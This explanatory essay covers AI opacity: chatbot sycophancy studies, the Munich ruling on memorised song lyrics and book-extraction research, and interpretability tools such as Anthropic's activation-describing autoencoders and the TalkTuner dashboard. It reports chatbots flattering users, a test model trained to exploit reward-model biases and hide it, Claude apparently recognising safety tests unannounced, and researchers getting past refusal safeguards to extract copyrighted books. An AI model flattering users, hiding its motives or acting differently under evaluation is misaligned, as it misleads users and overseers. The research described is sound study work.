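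*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did compare a chatbot with no chatbot, and its results are more reassuring. In the study, 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on decisions such as investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers, then decided with or without the chatbot. The chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. People who used it after leaning in opposite directions still ended up closer together than those who decided alone, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect, and users found it less useful.

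The two studies can both be right. In many of the decision tasks, the chatbot had useful facts to contribute, whereas in a quarrel it gets only one person's account. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people allow for the amount of flattery they are used to, and that flattery misleads them when there is more than they expect.

A chatbot can also mislead people without praising them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but a natural guess is that they go up by two. If the chatbot then gives 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules, the user becomes more confident without learning anything. An example such as 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess was wrong. When examples were drawn without regard to their guesses, 29.5 per cent of participants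 found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent when an ordinary chatbot chose the examples. Even a perfectly logical user would grow more confident in a wrong guess if they assumed that the chatbot had not chosen its examples to suit it.

### Whether users notice

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students each tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with an ordinary chatbot and the other with a flattering one. They achieved an average of 49 per cent of the possible improvement with the ordinary chatbot and 5 per cent with the flattering one. When asked afterwards, twelve said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots, and only seven described the difference in terms of agreement or a lack of other ideas. Several thought they had just asked one chatbot worse questions.

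People can recognise flattery when asked about it directly. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others (a difference of 2.3 standard deviations). But answering questions about flattery prompts people to look for it, and ChatGPT's users in April 2025 had no such prompt.

A single conversation also gives users little evidence of flattery. "This is a strong plan" reads the same whether the plan is strong or the chatbot would praise any plan. Researchers compare answers instead. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, they put each question to a model twice, once on its own and once with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". If the answer is right the first time and wrong the second, the user's belief has changed it. Users could make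 the same comparison in a fresh conversation, but they would first need a reason to suspect the chatbot.

### Update opacity

An unannounced update makes this harder, because users may go on relying on what they learned about the old version. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which even experts cannot say why an updated system gives a different output from the earlier version for the same input. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters identical findings for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better. The doctor has also learned from experience when to trust the old version, and may now trust the system in the wrong cases. Flattery could cause the same problem, because a sudden increase is likely to mislead users who allow only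 for the usual amount.

Human advisers also change their minds, often without saying why, but Hatherley argues that people can ask them for reasons, and that one system can affect millions of decisions at once. Asking the chatbot for reasons would not help much, as with the goblins.

Hatherley considers several remedies, mainly for fields such as medicine:

- A bi-factual explanation compares two things that both happened. It might tell a user why ChatGPT called a plan risky in March and brilliant in April. Current methods could only approximate the reasons, though, and a plausible but wrong explanation might make people overconfident.
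- An update card lists what has changed in a system's training data, performance and known biases. It describes the system in general and can't explain a particular answer. If a system changes every other day, keeping the cards current is hardly practical.
- Developers can also limit how much an update changes. Compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one still gets right. If the old version was right in 80 cases and the new one is right in 76 of those, compatibility is 95 per cent. Insisting on a high figure can hold back improvements, and the measure needs agreed right answers, which advice about a quarrel rarely has.

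Until these methods improve, Hatherley often prefers systems simple enough for people to follow when the stakes are high. ChatGPT's users don't have that option, because no system that simple can yet hold an open-ended conversation.

### Would a notice have been enough?

OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance. It later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes, and promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. But on 24 April such a list would not have included sycophancy, because OpenAI had not tested for it. OpenAI could have honestly announced that ChatGPT now had a more intuitive personality and that the company was making more use of feedback, but few readers would have concluded from this that they should be wary of praise.

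A notice with better information might not have protected them either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict, and some of them saw a permanent banner. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI made no detectable difference. People who instead saw a warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to return to it, but they were about as convinced as the others that they had been in the right, and no more willing to make amends.

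The study's title is a little too strong, because the warning may have made people slightly less sure that they were right. The effect could be up to about 0.2 standard deviations, which is more than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. They also tested only a general warning, and news that a familiar chatbot had just changed might make people more alert. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a more specific warning that appears only when a program detects harmful flattery in an answer. That warning would still have to change what people conclude about their quarrel, not just what they think of the chatbot.

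A notice could still have led some users to rely on ChatGPT less for a while, and outside researchers would have known when to repeat their questions to the model and compare the answers. But OpenAI would have protected users better by making that comparison itself before the release, using questions in which the user is plainly wrong. That test would not have required an explanation of the model's inner workings, and neither did the rollback, which OpenAI began before it had worked out the cause. The company needed to know how training had caused the flattery mainly for its next update, so that it could decide how much weight to give users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

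## When a chatbot repeats its training text word for word

ChatGPT's goblins and flattery came from rewards, while pre-training can lead a chatbot to reproduce particular texts almost word for word. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had breached copyright in this way. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, had sued over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Männer", "Atemlos" and the children's song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei".

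Memorisation is closer to overfitting than goblins or flattery are, because the model has fitted some of its training examples almost word for word. It may still do well on new text.

### What the lawyers typed

According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers simply asked ChatGPT what a song's lyrics were, who had written them and how the chorus went, then requested the first and second verses. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o without web search, so the lyrics had to come from the model itself. In some tests, they used customised versions of ChatGPT that they had told to act as an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly.

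ChatGPT returned recognisable lyrics for all nine songs, but it had altered each one. OpenAI argued that nearly all of these answers were therefore hallucinations, or text the model had made up. It also said that GEMA had provoked them by trying its questions several times and by setting up the expert role. To show how far a user can steer a chatbot, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a 13-part riddle whose combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. One part asked for six times six, which supplied the number in "36 Grad". The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA's case, because OpenAI had needed 13 leading questions to get a few lines, whereas GEMA's lawyers had simply asked for the lyrics.

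OpenAI's more basic defence was that the model contains no copies. It argued that the model's parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole of the training data, and that the model calculates the probability of a particular word only when it processes a prompt. The court did not dispute this description, but found that it made no difference. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. The model reproduced them in response to simple questions, and they were too long and complex for this to be chance, so the court concluded that the model contained them in some reproducible form. The court expressly left open how memorisation works, because copyright law covers copies in any form. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which leaves out the parts of a recording that people cannot hear and still counts as a copy.

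An exception in EU copyright law lets companies copy works to analyse them. The court accepted that this exception can cover the preparation of training data, but held that it does not cover works that can still be reproduced from the finished model.

The court had good reason to rule out chance. But it also said that the lyrics had passed completely into the parameters, which altered lyrics cannot establish. GEMA said that the model held the full texts and that the errors arose when the software drew words at random. That is plausible, as the arithmetic below shows, but the court did not measure whether it happened.

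The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in ChatGPT's answers, and to disclose how much it had used them and what it had earned. OpenAI must also pay damages, but the amount has not been settled. The court rejected GEMA's separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them. An appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich was still pending on 31 July 2026. That day, the same lower court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno, as the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026).

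### Measuring memorisation

Researchers can use a model's next-word probabilities to calculate how likely it is to reproduce a known passage. They feed in the passage, note the probability the model gives each correct word after the words before it, and multiply these probabilities together. Small differences per word add up quickly:

| Probability of each correct word | Chance of an exact 50-word passage | Chance of an exact 300-word lyric |
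|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

A model that gets each word of a text right 90 per cent of the time would reproduce 50 words without an error only about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent per word, it would usually reproduce a verse correctly, but it would reproduce a whole 300-word lyric exactly only one time in twenty. On average it would make about three errors in the lyric, assuming that one error did not lead to others. A model that had memorised lyrics well but not perfectly would therefore probably produce recognisable but slightly wrong versions.

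*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to passages of 50 tokens, which are somewhat shorter than 50 words. Given the text just before one such passage in *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's model Llama 1 13B had a probability of 0.1431, or about one in seven, of continuing exactly as the novel does. That is an average of roughly 0.96 per token. The paper counts a passage as extractable if the probability is at least 0.001, which corresponds to about 0.87 per token. Ordinary new text falls far below this threshold. At 0.3 per token, for instance, the chance would be less than one in 10^26.

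An older, simpler test has the model choose the most likely token at each step and checks whether the result matches the original. The *Gatsby* passage fails this test because those choices produce a slightly different version, which has a probability of 0.1477. A third version, also nearly right, has a probability of 0.0671. A reader would recognise any of the three as Fitzgerald's, and their combined probability is about 0.36, so a test that accepts only exact copies misses more than half of the risk.

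Counting near-copies is much harder than counting exact ones. If a model has 32,000 tokens to choose from, there are more than a trillion ways to change just one or two tokens in a passage of 50. Cooper and colleagues therefore keep only the 20 most promising partial continuations at each step and add up the probabilities of the near-copies they find. The total is a minimum because the search may miss some. When they tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages, 2.57 per cent were extractable in exact or nearly exact form, compared with 1.42 per cent when only exact copies counted.

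### Why some passages stick

Repetition in the training data is the best-supported cause of word-for-word copying. In the boiling-water example, one training step raised the probability of "pot" to 0.56. Training on the same sentence twice more would raise it to 0.72 and then 0.80, whereas a later sentence ending in "cup" would lower it. Real training steps add up in the same way when the text does not vary. A famous chorus, for example, appears on many websites with the same wording.

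This also suggests why distinctive wording should help. "Once upon a time" begins thousands of different stories, so the model can't predict much from it. An unusual line may occur in only one song, in which case the same words always follow it. Distinctive wording would not be enough by itself, though, because a strange sentence that appears once in trillions of words will have changed the model's parameters very little.

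*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found larger models memorise more. A rough calculation shows how much room they have. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, so a lyric of 300 words, or about 1,500 letters, needs about 1,500 bits. If a model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, as Morris and colleagues found in their experiments, the lyric takes up the capacity of just over 400 parameters. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters. That is ample space for any particular song but not for all the training text, so the number of times a text recurs matters a great deal.

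### Whole books

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether commercial models would reproduce much longer texts. In August and September 2025, they tried to recover eleven books still in copyright, and some older ones, from four models. They counted only long stretches that matched the book exactly or nearly so. The best run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered 95.8 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* novel, compared with 76.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent for Grok 3 and 4 per cent for GPT-4.1. Claude reproduced almost all of two books in copyright and two out of copyright.

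However, most of the experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, and the researchers had mostly chosen books they already knew another model had heavily memorised. They also used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk. Gemini and Grok complied with direct requests, but the researchers first had to overcome safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1. The study shows how much text researchers could extract from these models, but not how often ordinary users receive long quotations without asking for them.

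A model's ability to reproduce a book matters legally. Ahmed and colleagues point out that judges in two American cases found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, and noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their work.

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, but the text can remain in a model's parameters. Meta has released both the pre-trained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so Liu and colleagues could test them on the same books. The pre-trained version reproduced a great deal of text and the post-trained version hardly any. After the researchers trained the post-trained version further on writing that did not include these books, it reproduced most of the text again. The parameters must therefore have held the text all along, and post-training had only made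 the model much less likely to produce it.

Tests using 81 books by 47 authors showed something similar in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. As released, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After further training, the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 per cent of some books, including unbroken passages of more than 460 words.

In those percentages, a word counts as reproduced if it falls within any matching run of at least five words, in any of 100 attempts per excerpt. In the larger set of tests, the models reproduced an average of 48.5 per cent of a book by this measure, but only 5.6 per cent of the reproduced words were in runs of 50 or more. Liu and colleagues checked that chance matches could not account for the totals. A high percentage can still mean that a model reproduced only scattered phrases, whereas GPT-4o's runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9 per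 cent of *Coraline*.

### Where did this sentence come from?

A reader cannot tell whether a chatbot composed a fluent sentence or copied it. A student who hands the sentence in may be plagiarising without knowing it, and a company that prints it in an advertisement may be infringing copyright. People may also trust a chatbot's quotations too much. Anyone who asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of "Männer" would probably have assumed that they were all Grönemeyer's, but some weren't.

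A mechanism explanation would be of little use to these people. The Munich court decided its case without one, and a student worried about plagiarism has even less need to know which activations produced a sentence. Knowing where the text came from and who wrote it would help them. The chatbot can offer a source if asked, and for a famous song it may well name the right author. But that answer is also predicted text, so the user has to check it.

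A user can check whether a passage is copied by searching the web for a distinctive phrase in quotation marks, or by asking the same question again in a new conversation. A newly composed paragraph will almost never come out the same twice, but a model that gives each word of a memorized passage a probability of 0.99 will produce the same 50 words in both answers more than a third of the time. Stock phrases from post-training also recur, so a repeated disclaimer doesn't show that the chatbot is copying its training text.

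A web search can also miss the source. Liu and colleagues searched for the passages they had recovered in two collections of web text totalling more than 8 trillion tokens. They found no exact match for about 61 per cent of the passages, or for 90 per cent of those longer than 150 words. But almost all the books were in known collections of pirated books, which Liu and colleagues take as strong circumstantial evidence that the companies trained on complete copies. A commercial search engine may find more of the passages, because it also covers some scanned books.

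The most direct way to find the source is to search the training data. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes the training data of its OLMo models, released a tool for this called OLMoTrace. The tool looks for stretches of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps only those that are long or rare, which excludes phrases such as "on the other hand". It then retrieves documents that contain them, ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation, and shows them to the user beside the answer, with the matching text highlighted.

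The training data runs to several trillion tokens, so the tool cannot read through it for every answer. It uses an index prepared in advance, which lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find a phrase, the tool looks at the middle of the list, works out which half must contain the phrase, and repeats this with that half. For a list of 4 trillion positions, 42 steps are enough. A user sees the results within a few seconds.

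A match shows that the words were in the model's training data, but not that the model produced them because of that document. The same phrase may occur in thousands of documents, of which the tool displays only a few. The model might also have produced a common phrase from general patterns, and would have done so even without the matching documents. To prove the cause, researchers would have to retrain the model without those documents and see whether the phrase disappeared, which is far too expensive for a single answer. Five shared words mean very little, but a match of 50 unusual words is hard to explain except by memorisation, even if nobody can tell which of several copies the model learned from.

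Output can be copied from training text even when the tool finds no match, because one changed word splits an exact match in two. If a model alters every tenth word of a lyric, the longest match will be nine words, and the tool may discard it as too short. The tool could have missed the altered lyrics in the Munich case for this reason. A paraphrase or translation will contain even less matching text. A statement that does match a training document may still be false, since the document itself may be wrong.

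For most commercial chatbots, outsiders cannot run such a search because the companies do not publish their training data. In Munich, OpenAI argued that it could not reasonably be expected to name every source it had taken the lyrics from. Cofone attributes this kind of opacity to secrecy, and the companies could reduce it without understanding their models any better. Google already filters Gemini's output for copyrighted text, which lowered some of Gemini's scores in Liu and colleagues' tests. A company that can recognise a long quotation well enough to block it could also tell the user where it comes from.

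## Why a test version of Claude answered English questions in Russian

While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Researchers can trace a copied lyric by searching the training data for its words, but here they had nothing obvious to search for. Anthropic's researchers found the likely cause with a tool that turns a model's activations into English text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool and the investigation.

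In this case, researchers found a fault in the training data by making some sense of the numbers inside the model. Many people assume that nobody can make sense of these numbers, and that a learned system therefore has to be treated as a black box.

### From "vodka" to the training data

In one of these conversations, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. It still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The tool's descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it did so because it represented the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. The descriptions portrayed the user this way even before the word "vodka" appeared. A language model's activations at one point in a text depend only on the text so far, so "vodka" could not have caused these earlier activations.

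The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted the languages that the descriptions mentioned. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the answer began, but hardly mentioned other foreign languages. If the tool just tended to mention foreign languages, it would have mentioned the wrong ones too.

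The idea was persistent and often appeared before any plausible clue, so the researchers suspected faulty examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. They thought someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found examples that matched this description.

Such examples reward a model for guessing what language a prompt was first written in, and the clues can be faint. Suppose one English prompt in a thousand has a Russian answer in the training data, and a slightly odd phrase occurs in half of those prompts but in only 1 per cent of the others. A model that has learned these frequencies will answer a prompt containing that phrase in Russian about 5 per cent of the time. With two independent clues of this strength, this rises to 71 per cent, and with three, to 99 per cent. If "vodka" were one of three such clues, replacing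 it would still leave a 71 per cent chance of a Russian answer.

Finding the faulty examples makes this explanation very likely, though only retraining the model without them would prove it. A simple program that compared the language of each prompt with the language of its answer could also have found them, without anyone looking inside the model. But someone would have had to think of running it, and the researchers got that idea from the descriptions of the activations.

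### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic calls its tool a natural language autoencoder. An autoencoder consists of two parts, one that converts data into another form and one that tries to restore the original from it. In this case the other form is a few paragraphs of English. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains for general readers, the method uses three copies of the same language model:

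- The target model is the one under investigation. Researchers leave it unchanged and record its activations while it processes a text. Networks work through a text in a series of layers, and for most of this work the researchers took activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
- The verbaliser receives one activation, which the researchers insert into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a description of it.
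- The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers couldn't train the verbaliser on correct examples. Instead, they first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and list what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. When they skipped this stage in early experiments, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text.

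In the main stage of training, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions of activations, and the reconstructor converts each description back into an activation. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between this activation and the original. Suppose an activation consisted of only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8. If the reconstructor turns one description into 0.5 and 0.8, the error is 0.1² + 0², or 0.01. If it turns another into 0.9 and 0.4, the error is 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.25. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the first, while ordinary gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

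To judge the result, researchers calculate the share of variance explained:

share of variance explained = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's average error is 0.15, the share of error removed is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. These scores measure how accurate the reconstruction is, not how many of the description's statements are true. A description with some invented details can still lead to a fairly good reconstruction, and a description can also leave out the one fact that matters.

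The verbaliser and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code that hides a message in the English words. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information must have been in the text's ordinary meaning.

The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what the model wrote. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, had the reconstructor convert the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation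 at that point. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked cleanly only about half the time, but it could hardly have worked at all if the description were unrelated to how the model chose its rhyme.

### How far the descriptions can be trusted

The descriptions contain many made-up details. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were right about the general theme more often than about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. More training did not make false claims noticeably rarer.

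Researchers can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but they have no such text for a claim about what the model was taking into account. The verbaliser is also a large language model, and it might infer more than the activation contains. If an activation recorded only the word "vodka", the verbaliser might still write about a Russian user. The Russian case is convincing because the same theme recurred across the descriptions, appeared before the obvious clue, and led researchers to faulty data they could read for themselves.

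Other methods for reading networks need similar checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested so many regions without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues warn that many methods of explaining networks can also produce plausible explanations for a network whose parameters are still random. They want researchers to test each explanation against a specific alternative.

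Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to do this for a claim that nobody can check directly, that Claude recognises some safety tests without saying so. On a well-known set of programming problems, the descriptions pointed to such recognition in 26 per cent of cases, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations with Claude. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same, which suggests that the measure tracks recognition. The 26 per cent is a rough estimate, though, because the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each answer and counted the answer if even one description mentioned a test.

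Anthropic also tested whether the autoencoder could help an auditor uncover a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on texts about an invented Oxford study listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring chocolate in recipes. They then taught it to act on most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor, another AI model, succeeded if it discovered that the trained model was exploiting known faults in reward models. With the autoencoder but without access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools for reading activations.

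That is a large improvement on a poor result. If each attempt had an independent 13 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 75 per cent of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise which report was right. When the auditor could search the pre-training text, which contained the invented study, a plain search did well and the autoencoder added nothing.

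The computation required is a further obstacle. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens. The main training stage for an autoencoder on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. This much computation is practical for developers investigating a puzzling fault, but not for explaining every answer a chatbot gives.

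### Dictionaries of features

Older methods try to break an activation into parts that people can understand. The natural starting point is the neuron, a unit in the network that computes a single number. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to spread its concepts across the neurons in overlapping patterns.

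Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. Like the newer tool, a sparse autoencoder converts an activation into another form and back, but it uses a long, fixed list of patterns called features instead of sentences. "Sparse" means that it uses only a few features for each activation. As a toy example, suppose an activation is (2, 1, 3), and the list includes a feature for Russian, (1, 0, 1), and one for drinks, (0, 1, 1). The sparse autoencoder could describe the activation as two parts Russian and one part drinks, since 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3). Training produces the features without names, so a person or another model has to work out what each one stands for, usually by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

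A sparse autoencoder does only simple arithmetic on an activation, so it has less room to add false details than a model that writes paragraphs. But it can only represent ideas in its list of features. In Anthropic's auditing test, sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward model biases, which the auditor needed to find.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

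Since late 2025, several groups have argued that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied which neurons make the open model Llama 3.1 8B continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They ranked the neurons by their effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average values. With about 200 neurons left, the model's preference for the right verb was almost unchanged. Reaching the same accuracy with sparse autoencoders took at least as many features. Earlier studies had mostly measured neurons after a layer had mixed their outputs together. Measuring them before the mixing made the necessary groups about 100 times smaller.

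Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to establish the older view, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative values separately, about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In Cammarata's account, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things has often branched out from its original job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think them unrelated. Cammarata stresses that the 90 per cent figure is rough and depends on what counts as one job and how weak a response one includes.

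In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire supplied more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Another model then used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and it was right 95 per cent of the time, with random text as the comparison. They also switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step in most of the network, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

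Later that month, Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), which looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel and to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which connects two topics that otherwise have little in common. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer.

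In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons usually did better than a keyword search but worse than programs trained on labelled examples. Someone who only needs to catch harmful text may therefore be better off with a trained program, even though it is harder to understand.

### Why readable parts may not add up to an explanation

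A model whose neurons all had clear jobs could still be too large for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, measured how many neurons a model must keep at each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Across 23 open models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Listing the neurons the largest model needs for a single token, at 50 to a page, would take more than 5,700 pages.

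This is compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because they asked a much narrower question. They wanted to know why a model prefers one verb form to another, while inneratom-ai wanted to preserve nearly everything about the model's predictions. How long a mechanism explanation has to be depends heavily on what someone wants explained. An explanation of why a model chose "are" over "is" may be short enough to read in an afternoon, but an explanation of why it gave exactly the answer it did probably isn't.

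It is also uncertain how far the results apply to commercial chatbots. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models whose designs are secret, though it considers it reasonable to expect that some of the techniques will.

Two of the best-known research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of specific problems on which it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but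 now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of faults.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning will miss more. Lindsey's team gave priority to work that could help within about 18 months, but it has not shown that a full account is impossible. Still, these teams are now putting their effort elsewhere, which is a reason to doubt that a full account will come soon.

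The researchers needed only one recurring theme to find the faulty training examples behind the language switches, and did not have to explain why the model chose each Russian word. This counts against the idea that a learned system has to remain a black box to its makers. Outsiders could not have done the same because they had no access to Claude's activations or training data. Anthropic has released its code and some trained autoencoders for open models, so other researchers can try the method on those models.

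### TalkTuner, a dashboard for chatbot users

Someone who gets an answer in Russian can see the problem at once and ask for English, but a chatbot's guess about its user is harder to notice when the answer still reads well. In 2023, the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. According to *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025), ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, then switched to feminine forms when she suggested a dress. English doesn't mark gender this way, so an English speaker would have seen only the advice about the suit.

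Viégas then worked with Martin Wattenberg and other colleagues, mostly at Harvard, to build TalkTuner, a dashboard that displays a chatbot's estimates of its user's traits. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The chatbot is Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta, so the researchers could record its activations. A panel beside the conversation shows the estimated age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of the user, each with a confidence percentage.

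The percentages come from linear probes, which are much simpler than either kind of autoencoder. A probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. If the activation is (2, −1, 0.5) and the weights are (0.5, −0.4, 1), the total is 1 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.9, which converts to a confidence of 87 per cent. The real activations contain 5,120 numbers. To get an activation relevant to gender, for example, the software adds the words "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's message and records the activation at the end.

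To find the weights, Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users whose characteristics they knew. They had language models write about 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user, for example, was an adolescent or had a low income. They trained the probes on 80 per cent of these conversations and tested them on the rest.

A probe could find a pattern that the chatbot never uses. The researchers therefore trained a second set of probes for control, and used their weights to push the chatbot's activations towards one characteristic or its opposite. They asked 30 questions for each characteristic and had GPT-4 judge which of the two answers suited which kind of user:

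| Characteristic | Accuracy of the reading probe | GPT-4 matched the changed answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 97% |

The chatbot's answers could change in ways a user would never suspect. When asked about travel to Hawaii, it at first mentioned both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A traveller could check this on an airline's website but would have no particular reason to.

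TalkTuner lets users make the same changes by clicking to set a characteristic and having the chatbot answer again. This gives them something close to a counterfactual explanation. If the direct flights return when the status is changed to high, the chatbot had left them out because of its guess about the user's status.

### What people did with the dashboard

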